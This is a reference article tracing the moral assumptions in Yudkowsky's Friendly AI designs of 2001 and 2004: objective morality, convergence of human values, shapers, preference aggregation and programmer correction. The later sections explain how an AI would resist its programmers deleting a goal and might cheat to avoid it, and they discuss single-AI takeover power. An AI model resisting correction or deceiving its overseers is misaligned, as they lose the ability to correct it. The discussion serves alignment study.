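# Which moral assumptions passed from Creating Friendly AI (2001) into Coherent Extrapolated Volition (2004)

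## Background: two plans for a beneficial AI and the belief that came before them

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an artificial intelligence whose goals stay beneficial to people however capable it becomes. Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and then set out two plans for a Friendly AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes a machine that would find and repair its makers' moral mistakes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) keeps that ambition but changes the machine's goal to acting on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were.

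These plans rely heavily on three moral assumptions. The first is that people's values become more alike after reflection. The second is that someone, or the machine itself, can correct the designers' moral errors later, so nobody has to get morality right at the first attempt. The third is that what people would want with better knowledge and more thought should take priority over what they want now. A few years earlier, Yudkowsky had needed none of these assumptions because he expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to find the right morality by itself.

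### Why the first machine's goals seemed to settle everything

A seed AI is an AI built to understand and rewrite its own code so that it can improve itself repeatedly. The idea relies on a feedback loop that Yudkowsky (1999) explained through human history in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*. Intelligence produces technology, and once technology can raise intelligence, the smarter minds are better at producing still smarter ones. A hunter-gatherer and an Internet executive differ only in knowledge and culture, since by his account the human brain has not changed in fifty thousand years. Now the brain itself could change, and the first enhanced minds might take months, or only days, to build the next kind.

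The August 1999 mailing-list post *Re: Singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gives an idea of the speed Yudkowsky had in mind. He listed the ingredients as a planetary computer network, some open-source seed AI code, and a poorly secured laboratory at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company. His idea was that, with those in place, it would all happen too fast for people to panic.

By 2001, Yudkowsky's default planning assumption was a single seed AI that reaches superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology as quickly as physics allows, and so holds, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He wanted designs that would still work if the takeoff lasted only weeks or hours, if the programmers made fundamental philosophical errors, and if there were no second chance after an unrecoverable mistake. Under those conditions, nobody could overrule the AI or shut it down, so its goals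 would determine what happens to everyone else.

That conclusion depends heavily on a fast takeoff and on there being only one such machine. With a slow takeoff, or several rivals of similar strength, bad goals in one AI would still be dangerous, but other people and other machines might have time to respond. Yudkowsky knew he had picked the demanding case, but he also thought it was the most likely one. He pointed out that a design for the demanding case would also work in easier ones, just as a minivan can cross a bridge designed for tanks.

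### A machine that would find morality by itself

In November 1996, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) announced a web page with an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The term "Singularity" comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who used it for the point at which smarter-than-human minds arrive and prediction fails. In a later post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky recalled reading Vinge's sentence about the Singularity in a library book, thinking that Vinge was right, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life.

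"Interim" was the important word. Nobody knew the real meaning of life, so the sensible thing was to build something that could find out. In December 1998 another list member, Alejandro Dubrovsky, asked him for the chain of reasoning, and Yudkowsky (1998) laid it out in steps. Start with no values at all. Either every goal has zero value, or at least one goal has some. Write *p* for the probability that at least one does. If every goal is worthless then no action is better than any other, so that case adds nothing to a comparison between actions:

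value of an action = *p* × (its value if some goal matters) + (1 − *p*) × 0

As long as *p* is above zero, its size doesn't affect which action ranks highest, so one can act as if life has a meaning without having shown that it does. The last step in the argument is that superintelligence is worth building because it could work out this unknown goal and would then do what is right. On whether it would do what is right, Yudkowsky wrote only that "I don't see anything else for a superintelligence to do".

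In the post, he also assumed that moral questions have unique answers that are the same for every observer and independent of anyone's opinion. He assumed that nobody yet knew the true morality, and thought it was likely to be "as strange and alien as quantum physics or general relativity". He defended the first assumption by arguing that if it were false, acting on it could not be wrong, and he wanted to act on it anyway. This argument may show that the assumption is safe to adopt, but it is not evidence that the assumption is true.

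The weakest step in the argument is the one from knowing what is right to doing it. Even if there is a moral truth and a superintelligence discovers it, the machine can know that truth without caring about it. Two machines could have the same knowledge and intelligence but rank all outcomes in opposite orders. They would agree about all the facts, including the moral ones, and do opposite things. A philosopher who holds that genuine moral knowledge motivates whoever has it would reject this example, but Yudkowsky did not argue for that view in the post. He called the statements behind this step very probable and too complex to justify there.

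Dan Fabulich (1999) raised a different objection in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He argued that the opening choice leaves out a case, since a goal can have value to one agent and to nobody else. His own goals, he wrote, were very real, and mattered only to him. A world without any value drops out of the comparison, but a world with only personal value stays in it, because some actions are still better than others for the person choosing. That person must then weigh the chance of personal value against the chance of objective value.

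Yudkowsky still cared about people. In *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) wanted "to serve the ultimate good" and hoped it would include endless growth for every human being. He could only hope because, on his own premises, the ultimate good was unknown and did not depend on human preferences.

### How he gave the belief up

Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that at sixteen he made a huge philosophical blunder about how morality works, and concluded that he only had to create a powerful self-improving process and "wave it cheerily on its way". He didn't admit there was a problem until he was twenty. In section 5.6.2.5 of the 2001 text, he gave a shorter span of "at least one or two years" of relying entirely on the theoretical possibility of objective morality. The 2004 account probably covers the whole period of the mistake, while the 2001 account covers only its most extreme phase.

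In section 5.6.2.6, Yudkowsky used "objective morality" to mean moral propositions that have the standing of provable facts and can be derived without first accepting any moral proposition. He wrote that people want a meaning of life "that can be explained to a rock", and he traced this wish to a rule he found deep in human thinking: "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." Human values come from evolution and evolution from chemistry, and far enough back there is no valid cause from which they could inherit validity. Anyone who applies the rule strictly therefore loses every value they have. Yudkowsky had accepted this conclusion for a couple of years. He discarded every value he could, and kept only the reasons for preferring one outcome to another that followed from the mere possibility that an objective morality exists.

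His answer in 2001 was that the rule defeats itself, because if it removes every reason for preferring anything, it also removes the reason for applying it. But a footnote gives the more practical reason that he said had actually made him abandon his earlier position. An objective morality might exist and still require some starting content before a mind could find it. The machine in the 1998 argument started as a blank slate, so it might never find the moral truth even if there is one, and somebody has to choose what to put in. Once he had accepted that, he could also take seriously the possibility that objective morality is impossible, and ask what would be worth wanting in that case.

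Yudkowsky gave the belief less weight but did not discard it. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) treats objective morality as "simply being one of the possibilities", with a probability above zero, and holds that a Friendly AI should cope equally well whether or not it exists. The AI's stability comes from renormalization, in which it uses the whole of its present standards to judge and rewrite its parts. Of objective morality as a foundation, he wrote, "I'll take that if I can get it". The next year, in *Re: Getting up in the morning*, Yudkowsky (2002) explained the search for a meaning of life as an accident of evolution, but insisted that until one understands how the accident happened, one cannot be sure the question has no answer. He also wrote that he needed to update his FAQ.

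The whole argument in 1998 had depended on there being a grand unifying theory of morality. By 2004 Yudkowsky thought such a theory "quite unlikely", but Coherent Extrapolated Volition still allowed for one. If some chain of moral reasoning is so compelling that any open-minded person must follow it, then a machine that works out what people would think will reach it too.

Yudkowsky later judged his earlier view more harshly. In the 2008 essay *The Moral Void*, he asked why anyone should listen to an external morality that told them to kill, and what they would have wished it to command instead, then suggested, "Maybe you should just do that?" In *Beyond the Reach of God*, from the same year, he traced his error to an unspoken disbelief that the future could really turn out badly. That explanation fits the 1998 post rather well, though people's accounts of their own old motives deserve some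 caution. The post compares a world where life has meaning with one where it has none, but leaves out a world where life has meaning and somebody builds a superintelligence that does the wrong thing.

### The two documents

In September 2000, Yudkowsky paused work on a longer paper, "Coding a Transhuman AI", to write what he expected to be a small companion piece. Eight months later, that piece, *Creating Friendly AI*, had grown to 740 kilobytes, while everything else in the longer paper came to 360. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) released a draft for open comment on 18 April, and the Singularity Institute launched version 1.0 on 15 June. A later typeset edition runs to about 280 pages, including the glossary. The text was meant to provide the background for the Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI.

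Nearly all of *Creating Friendly AI* concerns design. The summary on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes its subject as the architecture of goal systems rather than goal content, which matches Yudkowsky's own priorities. He distinguished three problems: getting an AI to make a certain decision correctly, getting it to learn such things, and getting it to *want* to learn them. He considered the last unique to Friendly AI. For goal content, he adopted a working model called "volition-based Friendliness", in which the AI fulfils the requests of sentient beings and causes them no involuntary pain, death or alteration. He expected the details to need correction, and called one of his central conclusions, that the finished design could handle any moral problem a human could, "still very tentative".

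Coherent Extrapolated Volition (2004) is a 37-page essay that Yudkowsky first circulated as "Collective Volition". It updates only the part of the theory about what the AI should aim at. The technical side, Yudkowsky wrote, "is not discussed here". He considered choosing a goal about midway in theoretical difficulty, easier than designing a framework that does not automatically wipe out the human species, and he worried that people would argue about the goal because it was fun. Members of SL4, a mailing list he ran, had to donate ten dollars to the Institute for the right to speculate for 48 hours about what the plan would produce. He dated the essay's contents to May 2004, reported that they had gone out of date within two days, and said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

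This difference in scope limits what a comparison can prove. If Coherent Extrapolated Volition leaves out a correcting mechanism from Creating Friendly AI, Yudkowsky may have abandoned the mechanism, or he may have been writing about something else. Conflicts between the two papers' goals are better evidence that he changed his mind, but they are not conclusive, because the 2001 goal was a working model that he expected the AI to improve on.

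### What convergence means

In 2001 Yudkowsky introduced convergence, which means reaching the same result from different starting points. His example was a machine that adds 5 to 62, 4 to 63 and 2 to 65. Wherever it starts, it ends at 67, so an observer can predict that it will add 3 to 64. Applied to AI, convergence means that programming teams with different opinions and blind spots would end up with the same Friendly AI. Each AI would still exist because particular people wrote its code, but the claim is that other people would have produced the same one.

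At least three separate claims go by this name, so it is easy to confuse how much agreement each one requires. The strongest, which was the late-1990s belief, is that all possible minds would agree on what to do if they were intelligent enough. The two machines with reversed rankings are a standard kind of objection to it.

A narrower claim is that all humans would agree after enough reflection. This claim is about the psychology of one species, so it could be true even if most possible minds are indifferent to human morality. It would not help with an AI whose builders had not made it care about human conclusions. The narrowest claim is that humans would reach enough agreement to act on, which could be true even if they always disagreed about many things.

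In the 2001 text complete convergence is the ideal and "sufficient" convergence is the requirement. Yudkowsky attached three conditions to it:

- The result must converge at least as far as human intuitions already do. His example was that probably 95% of people would call it unfriendly to exterminate humanity in order to solve the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics. The figure is a guess.
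- The result must be at least as good as what any living human would reach, or any human mind copied into a computer and raised to superintelligence. Any doubt that remains between this AI and a better one must be small next to the risk of planetary catastrophe from other causes, such as biological warfare.
- Whatever stays unsettled must matter little to each person. What anyone could win or lose from it has to be tiny beside the gain that everybody shares, or else so unpredictable that nobody can tell in advance who would benefit.

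Only the first of these directly requires agreement in moral judgement. The third is closer to a political bargain, in which people can keep disagreeing as long as they have little reason to fight over who programs the machine. He expects some convergence among human moralities because people share many of the causes that produce moral beliefs.

### Premises and checked conditions

A plan can treat an assumption as a premise or as a condition to check. If the assumption is a premise, the plan needs it to be true and will fail without warning if it is false. If it is a condition, the plan includes a way to test it while the plan runs and a safe way to stop if the test fails. For example, a pilot who takes off believing the tank is full is relying on a premise, but reading the fuel gauge first would make the same belief a condition to check.

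In 1998 Yudkowsky assumed that a superintelligence would do what is right. If he was wrong, no one would find out until the superintelligence existed. Coherent Extrapolated Volition (2004) instead had the machine measure how far human wishes agree. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, in which case the attempt should "fail visibly and safely".

A check is useful only if it is accurate and people are willing to stop when it fails. An AI that measures agreement among idealized wishes must predict those wishes accurately. An AI that corrects its designers' errors must start with enough right to recognize an error, and Yudkowsky conceded in 2001 that some correct content is necessary at the outset. The priority of idealized wishes over present ones is the hardest of the three assumptions to turn into a test, because the AI must ask either people as they are now,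 which lets present wishes decide, or the people they would become, which already assumes that idealized wishes take priority.

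## 2001: why human moralities were expected to converge

Convergence was mostly a premise in 2001, though Yudkowsky argued for it at length in *Creating Friendly AI*. The paper contains his strongest version of the claim that different programming teams would end up with the same machine. Once a team has decided to build a Friendly AI, he wrote, the result is "not a Friendly AI, but the Friendly AI".

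He qualified this almost immediately, saying that the AI needs some correct moral content to start from, just as a seed AI needs enough working code to think about improving its code.

*Creating Friendly AI* argues roughly that people's moral beliefs have causes, many of which are either factual beliefs that anyone can check or mental traits that nearly all humans share. It concludes that an AI that learned the causes along with the beliefs could remove the mistakes among them, and should then hold nearly the same morality whoever taught it.

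### Moral disputes with a factual core

Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want everyone to drive on the right, and the Sinisters on the left. Both factions ultimately want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. The inhabitants would call this a moral issue and take positions partly out of loyalty to their faction. An outsider would tell them to count the accidents, and a perfectly Friendly traffic controller would use whichever side was safer.

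Yudkowsky invented a planet for his example because he couldn't think of an interesting real issue that people had argued entirely in utilitarian terms, meaning by its effects on welfare. The example is easy because both sides want exactly the same thing. Suppose instead that driving on the left saved lives but made every journey longer. Two people could accept all the figures and still disagree about how many hours of other people's time a life is worth, which a traffic study couldn't settle.

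Even a philosopher devoted to moral relativism, he wrote, can't make moral decisions completely free of testable beliefs. This general point is more modest and harder to deny, and it implies that correcting factual mistakes will change some moral beliefs. The corrections won't always bring people into agreement, though, since two people may agree only because they share a mistake.

### Vehicle 4,145

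An AI that learns morality from people must be able to go beyond what they have told it. To show how this could start, Yudkowsky described a traffic-control AI, the "Travel AI", whose programmers want every vehicle to reach its destination at 40 miles per hour. Instead of stating this rule, they tell the AI that vehicle 4,383 should go at 40, then vehicle 4,384, and so on through thousands of cases. When vehicle 4,145 turns up, a falling refrigerator hits all the programmers before they can give an instruction about it.

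The AI could still form a guess, in any of these ways:

- It could predict what the programmers would have said, and assume that the right speed for a vehicle doesn't change at the moment they say it.
- It could look for the shortest description that fits all the earlier cases, which is 40 for every vehicle.
- It could reason about the programmers. People who give thousands of matching instructions probably have one general rule in mind, so the AI can follow the rule.

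Even a very weak guess affects what the AI does. If the AI sees a 10% chance that the goal is stable over time and a 10% chance that the programmers will say "40", it has 1% support for sending the vehicle off at 40. If it has no evidence against this, it sends the vehicle, though with a hundredth of the usual priority. If a programmer then told the AI, with a stated confidence of 0.001%, that this vehicle should go at 39, the AI would still favour 40. Yudkowsky called this a tiny amount of programmer independence. He conceded in a footnote that the programmers' earlier statements still determined everything, so the AI was independent only of what they might say next.

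The argument requires the AI to treat instructions as evidence about a target outside itself, which *Creating Friendly AI* calls external reference semantics. It also requires a pattern for the AI to find. The traffic instructions have one because a single rule produced them. The argument applies to morality only if human moral judgements also have a common source.

### Surnames and the demand for a reason

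Yudkowsky looked for that source in the way people argue. In his example, somebody proposes that a Friendly AI should give only half weight to requests from people whose surnames end in "p". Most people would refuse at once, because they can see no cause for the exception. The proposer then says that she would be miserable in a world where these "Pfolk" were equal citizens. The usual answer is that people count equally, and that this outweighs her misery. She then argues that Pfolk are responsible for 90% of all mime performances and deserve what they get.

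In her last attempt, she still argues for discrimination, but she now accepts that unequal treatment needs a reason, and that the reason must be a real difference between people that others could check. Yudkowsky called this demand moral symmetry. He distinguished it from moral equality, a principle that people can accept or reject. Moral symmetry is a pressure on how humans reason, so it appears even in arguments against equality.

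He traced the pressure to people's expectation that decisions, like events, have causes, and to a long history of persuading others and resisting persuasion. John Doe can't win over Sally Smith with the philosophy "Look out for John Doe", so he has to appeal to her interests or find reasons that would hold for anybody. Over time, people who argue in public learn to state their morality as if it were simply true, whether or not objective moral truth exists.

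People often profess fair and generous principles and then do what suits them, and Yudkowsky made this hypocrisy part of his case. Humans rationalize, which means they reach a convenient conclusion first and justify it afterwards. In his account, evolution could therefore give people such principles with little loss of fitness, because they would find excuses not to follow them. Without the excuses, he thought, the principles could make people total altruists 99.9% of the time, though the number is rhetorical. An AI with no tendency to rationalize could apply the principles that people profess.

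This is ingenious, but Yudkowsky needed more than moral symmetry and the habit of giving reasons to derive altruism. Moral symmetry excludes the surname rule as arbitrary, but it allows "everyone should put their own children first" as well as a rule of caring for everyone equally, because both give every parent the same permission. It also allows "everyone should look after themselves". Plenty of people also defend loyalty to family, country or faith openly, with no sense that they are making excuses.

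### Teaching the causes along with the verdicts

In Yudkowsky's design, a shaper is a cause of moral beliefs that the AI learns along with the beliefs. One shaper is moral equality, which comes from moral symmetry, which in turn comes from the general habit of expecting causes. The AI would learn all three, as well as what people think of the causes. For instance, people tend to respect an idea that spread because others could defend it in public, and to distrust one that spread by appealing to hatred and fear.

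An AI that knows what caused a programmer's moral statement can correct errors the programmer hasn't noticed. If the statement came from a sound principle and a false belief, the AI keeps the principle, corrects the belief, and works out again what follows. For example, if the programmer wants to halve the weight of Pfolk because they supposedly perform so much mime, the AI can check who performs mime and find that it has nothing to do with surnames.

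But if Pfolk really do give 90% of the performances, the factual check gives the AI no reason to reject the discrimination. To reject it, the AI must judge that performing mime is not an offence, or that nobody should suffer for what others with similar names have done. These are moral judgements that the AI must already have learned.

People often can't say why they hold a moral view, so Yudkowsky added anchors. An anchor is a moral judgement whose causes are not fully known, marked so that the AI looks for them. For example, a programmer might tell the AI not to read users' private letters because it would take too long. Once the AI is fast, that reason no longer applies, and an AI that had stored only the reason would start reading the letters. With an anchor, the AI treats the programmer's discomfort as evidence of a better reason that she failed to put into words, and looks for it.

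The anchor refers to a physical fact about what was happening in her brain when she objected. The AI could learn about this by asking her more questions or reasoning from what it knows about people, and in principle a superintelligence could scan her brain without harming it. Programmers can't get extra safety by putting the strongest possible anchor on everything that worries them, because the AI would infer that they were nervous and give the anchors only as much weight as the nervousness deserved.

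Yudkowsky's main prediction about programmers, drawn from shapers, was that if two people each taught one of two such AIs, the AIs would end up more alike than their teachers. People who are repeatedly asked "why?" tend to fall back on reasons their audience will share, so an AI that keeps asking will turn out much the same with either teacher. If both teachers also tell their AIs explicitly that the result shouldn't depend on the teacher, the AIs will "quite probably" be identical.

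Nobody had run this experiment in 2001, and Yudkowsky offered no data for it. He expected a young AI's guesses about shapers to be useless, or right only by coincidence, because moral philosophy is among the most sophisticated subjects. He allowed that these guesses might still be useless when the AI first became capable of a very fast takeoff. In that case, its builders would be relying on this kind of learning before they had ever seen it work.

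### Three layers of a person

Asking "why?" leads to shared reasons only if people have enough in common at the bottom. Yudkowsky set out what he thought they share in a section on the actual definition of Friendliness, which his April draft had jokingly called the "secret" one. He divided a person into three layers:

- The panhuman layer contains the complex mental machinery that at least 99% of people without neurological disorders have in common.
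- The Gaussian layer contains differences of degree, such as how able someone is or how strongly they feel an emotion. These usually follow a bell curve.
- The personality layer contains an individual's beliefs, memories and ideas.

*Creating Friendly AI* bases its expectation of a large panhuman layer on evolutionary theory, drawing on the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. Complex mental machinery needs many genes working together. A new gene that helps only in combination with an older one will not spread unless the older one is already common. Complex machinery therefore gets built on parts that nearly everyone has, and soon nearly everyone has the new part as well.

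That is a decent argument for shared machinery, but shared machinery can produce different results. Almost every child can learn a language, and children grow up speaking thousands of different ones. Yudkowsky would put such differences in the personality layer, and he doubted that anything in that layer mattered to the final outcome. If something did, a majority vote could settle it. He gave no argument for this doubt at that point, although the personality layer includes people's religion and politics and most of the things they have fought wars over.

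Yudkowsky defined programmer independence to mean that the AI's morality should rest only on the panhuman and Gaussian layers, with nothing taken from the programmer's personality. He answered "Absolutely nobody!" to the question of who he was to decide what Friendliness is.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, the AI moves from individuals to humanity by superimposing everyone's preferences. One person's preference is like a cloud, dense around the outcomes that satisfy it well and thin around those that barely do. Adding together everyone's clouds for the same panhuman preference should produce a slightly larger cloud that still has a clear centre. For abilities, the AI takes those that are good according to its shapers and raises them to the top of the human range or far beyond.

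Overlaying people's preferences could make the AI independent of its programmers without requiring people to agree. Two teams that measure the average height of humanity will get the same answer even though people differ in height. Similarly, two AIs could find the same centre for a population whose members never agree. Yudkowsky also expected people to agree more once they corrected their errors, but that is a separate route to a single answer. If overlaying works, it supports the idea of "the Friendly AI" but leaves open whether human values become more alike after reflection.

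### Does selfishness cancel out?

Selfishness is as universal among humans as any other trait, including generosity. Yudkowsky argued that selfish aims point in different directions because each person favours a different self. Added together, they favour each person weakly and about equally. Altruistic aims reinforce one another because they point the same way, especially when people state them in terms that apply to anyone. He compared selfish aims to ordinary incoherent light and altruistic aims to a laser, and used the comparison again in 2004.

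Yudkowsky gave no numbers, so the calculation here is this reference's own. Take 10,000 people and treat each person's aims as arrows. Everyone has a selfish arrow of length 1 in a random direction, independent of everyone else's, and an altruistic arrow of length 0.05 in a direction that all of them share. Each person is then twenty times as selfish as altruistic. Independent arrows partly cancel, and the typical length of their sum grows only with the square root of their number. Arrows in the same direction simply add up:

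selfish sum ≈ √10,000 × 1 = 100

altruistic sum = 10,000 × 0.05 = 500

So the altruistic sum is five times the selfish sum, even though every member of the population is overwhelmingly selfish. The ratio depends on the size of the population. With 100 people, the selfish sum is 10 and the altruistic sum only 5, and the two are equal at 400 people. For the roughly six billion people alive in 2001, the altruistic sum would be about 3,900 times larger. Yudkowsky's comparison with a laser is a good one, as long as the selfish aims are independent.

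They probably aren't. People want things for themselves in groups, as members of a family, a class, a nation or a religion. If 1,000 of the 10,000 want the same thing for their own group, their arrows alone add up to 1,000, which is twice the altruistic sum. Small correlations across the whole population are enough too. Write *r* for the average overlap between two people's selfish arrows, where 0 means no overlap on average and 1 means that they point the same way. For *N* people the typical selfish sum becomes

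√(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*)

With 10,000 people and an overlap of 0.01, the selfish aims sum to about 1,005, about twice the altruistic sum. The two sums are equal at an overlap of about 0.0024. A larger population no longer favors altruism much, because once selfish aims overlap at all, their sum also eventually grows in proportion to the number of people.

The shared altruistic direction is just as doubtful. Much of what people do for others is for their own children and friends, and these aims point in different directions for different people, as selfish aims do. Only impartial altruism adds up across the population. The 0.05 figure for it is illustrative. Adding arrows also requires a common scale for how strongly different people want things, and someone who wants everything very intensely would get a longer arrow.

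It counts in Yudkowsky's favour that many selfish aims don't conflict. Ann wants to stay alive and so does Bob, and a powerful enough AI could satisfy both. Aims like these don't have to cancel out for the plan to work, because giving equal weight to everybody's selfish aims already looks a lot like concern for everybody. Cancelling matters for things that people can't all have, such as power over each other.

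Yudkowsky added a majority vote of overlaid humanity to settle basic fairness, though higher layers might be open to compromise. In his example, two children are arguing over a candy bar. The boy says he should get all of it, and the girl says they should split it evenly. The fair answer is half each, because giving the boy three-quarters as a compromise would reward him for asking for more. If 95% of humanity agrees that an even split is "irreducibly fair", he argued, it makes no difference that the other 5% each think it fairer to get the entire Solar System themselves.

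The 95% figure is a supposition. Voting also differs from adding up arrows because it ignores how strongly people want things. This is an advantage, since a greedy or fanatical minority can't win by wanting more. But a vote also gives a united majority whatever it wants. If 95% of people thought it basically fair that the other 5% should serve them, the same rule would decide in their favor. Yudkowsky could answer that moral symmetry would stop people from thinking so once they had reflected, but then the quality of the reflection would protect the minority, and the vote would add no protection.

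Adding up also strengthens anything people share and can state in general terms. The wish to see wrongdoers suffer is probably as widespread as generosity, and people often put it in impartial language, as the woman who disliked Pfolk did when she said they deserve what they get. To keep altruism and leave out vengeance, the AI needs another way to tell good shared traits from bad ones.

### How much agreement is enough

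Yudkowsky's three requirements for "sufficient" convergence, listed earlier, are much weaker than requiring a single perfectly unique answer, "the Friendly AI". They differ in how much human agreement they need.

Yudkowsky used the term "definitional feasibility" for the requirement that the AI's solution converge at least as far as human intuitions do. People have to agree well enough to tell a Friendly AI from, say, one that cares only about cats. In his FAQ he compared this to telling a computer mouse from a keyboard. A clever arguer might twist the description of one until it fits the other, but nobody actually confuses them. This is a sensible reply to the claim that "Friendly" is too vague to mean anything, but it gives little guidance on what an AI should do, since people who all oppose human extinction can still disagree about nearly everything else.

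"Navigational feasibility" compares the AI with a superintelligent human and with other risks to the planet, and hardly depends on whether humans agree with each other. A superintelligent human is an imperfect standard, since such a person might have started with a bad character or damaged their own morality while enhancing themselves. The requirement also becomes easier to meet as the rest of the world becomes more dangerous, so a frightened team could accept an AI it would otherwise reject.

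Yudkowsky called the last requirement, that whatever remains unsettled should matter little to each person, "normative political feasibility". A very productive AI might well achieve this for material things. If everyone becomes a thousand times richer, few people will fight over the last 1%. This argument is less convincing for people who care about something other than their own share. Someone who believes that killing animals for food is mass murder will not regard personal wealth as compensation for an AI that allows it. Yudkowsky wrote the requirement in terms of what each human "stands to gain or lose", which leaves out this kind of disagreement.

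A team could meet all of these requirements and still build one of many possible AIs. Yudkowsky expected to do much better, because he thought the AI would remove the invalid causes of moral belief and keep the valid ones.

### Which causes count as valid?

Some of this sorting requires very few moral assumptions. To reject a moral belief that depends on a false claim about mime, the AI only needs to accept that moral beliefs shouldn't depend on false claims. Rationalization is also mostly a fault in reasoning, and people object to it in others even when they do it themselves. But distrusting an idea because it spread through hatred requires a more substantial moral assumption, since someone who thinks hating evil people is a virtue would consider that a good way for an idea to spread.

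Evolutionary history doesn't provide a neutral standard for choosing between moral symmetry and rationalization. On Yudkowsky's own account, moral symmetry owes a lot to our ancestors' need to persuade each other, and rationalization survived because it let them escape the consequences of what they had said. Both exist because they were useful to the people who had them, so he needs some further reason to keep one and remove the other. The obvious candidate is that moral symmetry leads to fairness and altruism, but using that reason would be circular because altruism was supposed to be the argument's conclusion.

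Yudkowsky saw that his design was circular and defended it by distinguishing two kinds of circularity. In what he called circular logic, a claim supports itself, but its opposite could do so just as easily, as in "Obey the programmers, because the programmers say so." In a circular dependency, many different principles are tested against each other, and a claim that somebody has slipped in will stand out because nothing else supports it. Renormalization depends on this mutual testing. He wanted the deepest standards to resemble rules of thinking more than moral statements, and the AI to distrust any moral statement that could justify itself.

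People do revise their own morality in roughly this way, and there is no obvious alternative. The method would catch the surname rule, but it is much less useful against a complete rival morality whose parts also support each other. For example, an AI's teachers might put loyalty to kin above everything, admire courage in defending it, and regard impartiality as a trick for getting favours from strangers. If asked to clean up its principles, this AI would find moral symmetry suspicious and remove it. Even if it were free of factual errors and self-deception, its morality would end up far from that of an AI with altruistic teachers.

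Yudkowsky more or less granted this in his conditions. An AI will overcome rationalization, he wrote, "as long as the seed philosophy starts out" in favour of altruism and against rationalization. It shouldn't matter where these beliefs come from, but they have to be there. His final recipe also begins with explicit decisions that the programmers put in, including a decision to converge, a prejudice against circular logic, and a decision to absorb the programmers' shapers and correct them. Even with all of these, his conclusion about the finished design was tentative.

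A defender can say that these starting points are few and popular. Hardly anybody argues for self-deception, and nearly everyone objects to programmers imposing their private morality on the world. Yudkowsky gave that objection as a good example of a shared intuition. If every team likely to build such an AI started from these points, the teams might well arrive at the same morality. That hope is reasonable, but it applies to well-meaning teams that already have a good deal in common.

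Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, doubted that the builders would be like that. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he complained that neither the Institute's guidelines nor the longer book gave a rigorous standard for words like "valid" and "good", so wealthy organizations could define them to suit themselves. He also pointed out that an AI can't separate most of humanity into three layers until it is superintelligent, and that until then it learns under whatever values its programmers have chosen. When a defender replied that the guidelines were about minds that derive their own values, Hibbard answered that values can come only from other values. Yudkowsky had already accepted that the AI needs some moral content to start with, so they disagreed about how bad that content could be before the AI could no longer correct it.

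## 2001: how the AI was to correct its makers' mistakes

Hibbard worried that an AI will keep whatever values its makers choose for it. This is true of ordinary goal-driven machines, and Yudkowsky had explained why two years earlier. Much of *Creating Friendly AI* describes how to build a machine that behaves differently. In his ideal case, the AI would act well even if all its programmers were wrong about what acting well means.

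### Why an AI protects the goals it has

A supergoal is a goal the AI holds for its own sake, and all its other goals derive from its supergoals. Suppose an AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and the programmers decide that G3 was a mistake. Before they can delete it, the AI compares two futures by its current goals. If it stops them, its future self will work for all three goals, so it predicts success on all three. If it lets them go ahead, its future self will work only for G1 and G2, so it predicts success on only two and stops the programmers.

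The AI reaches this result because it scores both futures by its current goals, and by those goals the deletion is a loss. It needs no survival instinct or hostility. Yudkowsky noted one exception, that an AI might accept a change if the programmers would otherwise destroy it, but he added that it would do even better to cheat if it thought it could get away with it.

Plans don't cause the same trouble. If the AI pursues S1 only because it expects S1 to lead to G1, and then learns that S1 does nothing for G1, it drops S1. It can approve of this in advance, because it expects such evidence to turn up mainly when S1 really is useless. Yudkowsky wanted supergoals to work the same way. Under external reference semantics, the AI treats its supergoals as guesses about a target outside itself, called Friendliness. The programmers know something about that target, so when they try to delete G3, the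 AI learns that G3 was probably a bad guess.

Attaching a probability to each goal isn't enough. If certain signals simply raise or lower the numbers, the system is equivalent to one with goals of different strengths, and it will probably end up pursuing the signals. What matters is how the AI represents its task:

- It could aim at whatever its memory holds under the label "Friendliness". It could then succeed by storing something easier there, a failure known as wireheading.
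- It could aim at a fixed description, such as "fulfil requests and don't violate anyone's volition". This removes the temptation to cheat, but the AI will defend the description against its programmers as well.
- It could aim at something in the outside world that the description only approximates. Changing the description then doesn't change the target, and a correction from the programmers helps the AI reach it.

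### How much a programmer's word is worth

Yudkowsky worked through an example in which the AI is considering some action X and thinks it 90% likely to be Friendly. He imagined 100,000 possible cases and divided them by what the programmer does:

| | Programmer approves | Programmer objects | Programmer is silent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
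| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

If the programmer approves, only the 72,100 cases in the first column remain possible. X is Friendly in 72,000 of them, so the probability that X is Friendly rises from 90% to 99.86%. If she objects, the probability that X is unFriendly rises from 10% to 9,000 out of 9,009, or 99.90%. Either answer makes the AI nearly certain, even the one that contradicts its strong initial belief.

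The programmer's silence is also evidence. Programmers are more likely to comment on something bad than on something good, so silence raises the probability that X is Friendly to 17,991 out of 18,891, or 95.24%. Yudkowsky called this an unintended consequence, and it could be dangerous if she is silent because she is asleep or because the AI didn't tell her about X.

The figures in the table depend on her being a good judge. Suppose she has a blind spot about actions like X and approves of them 80% of the time, whether or not they are Friendly. Her approval then leaves the probability at 90%, where it started. An AI that doesn't know about the blind spot will still raise it to 99.86%. So this calculation lets programmers correct the AI, but it can't help the AI correct a mistake the programmers don't notice.

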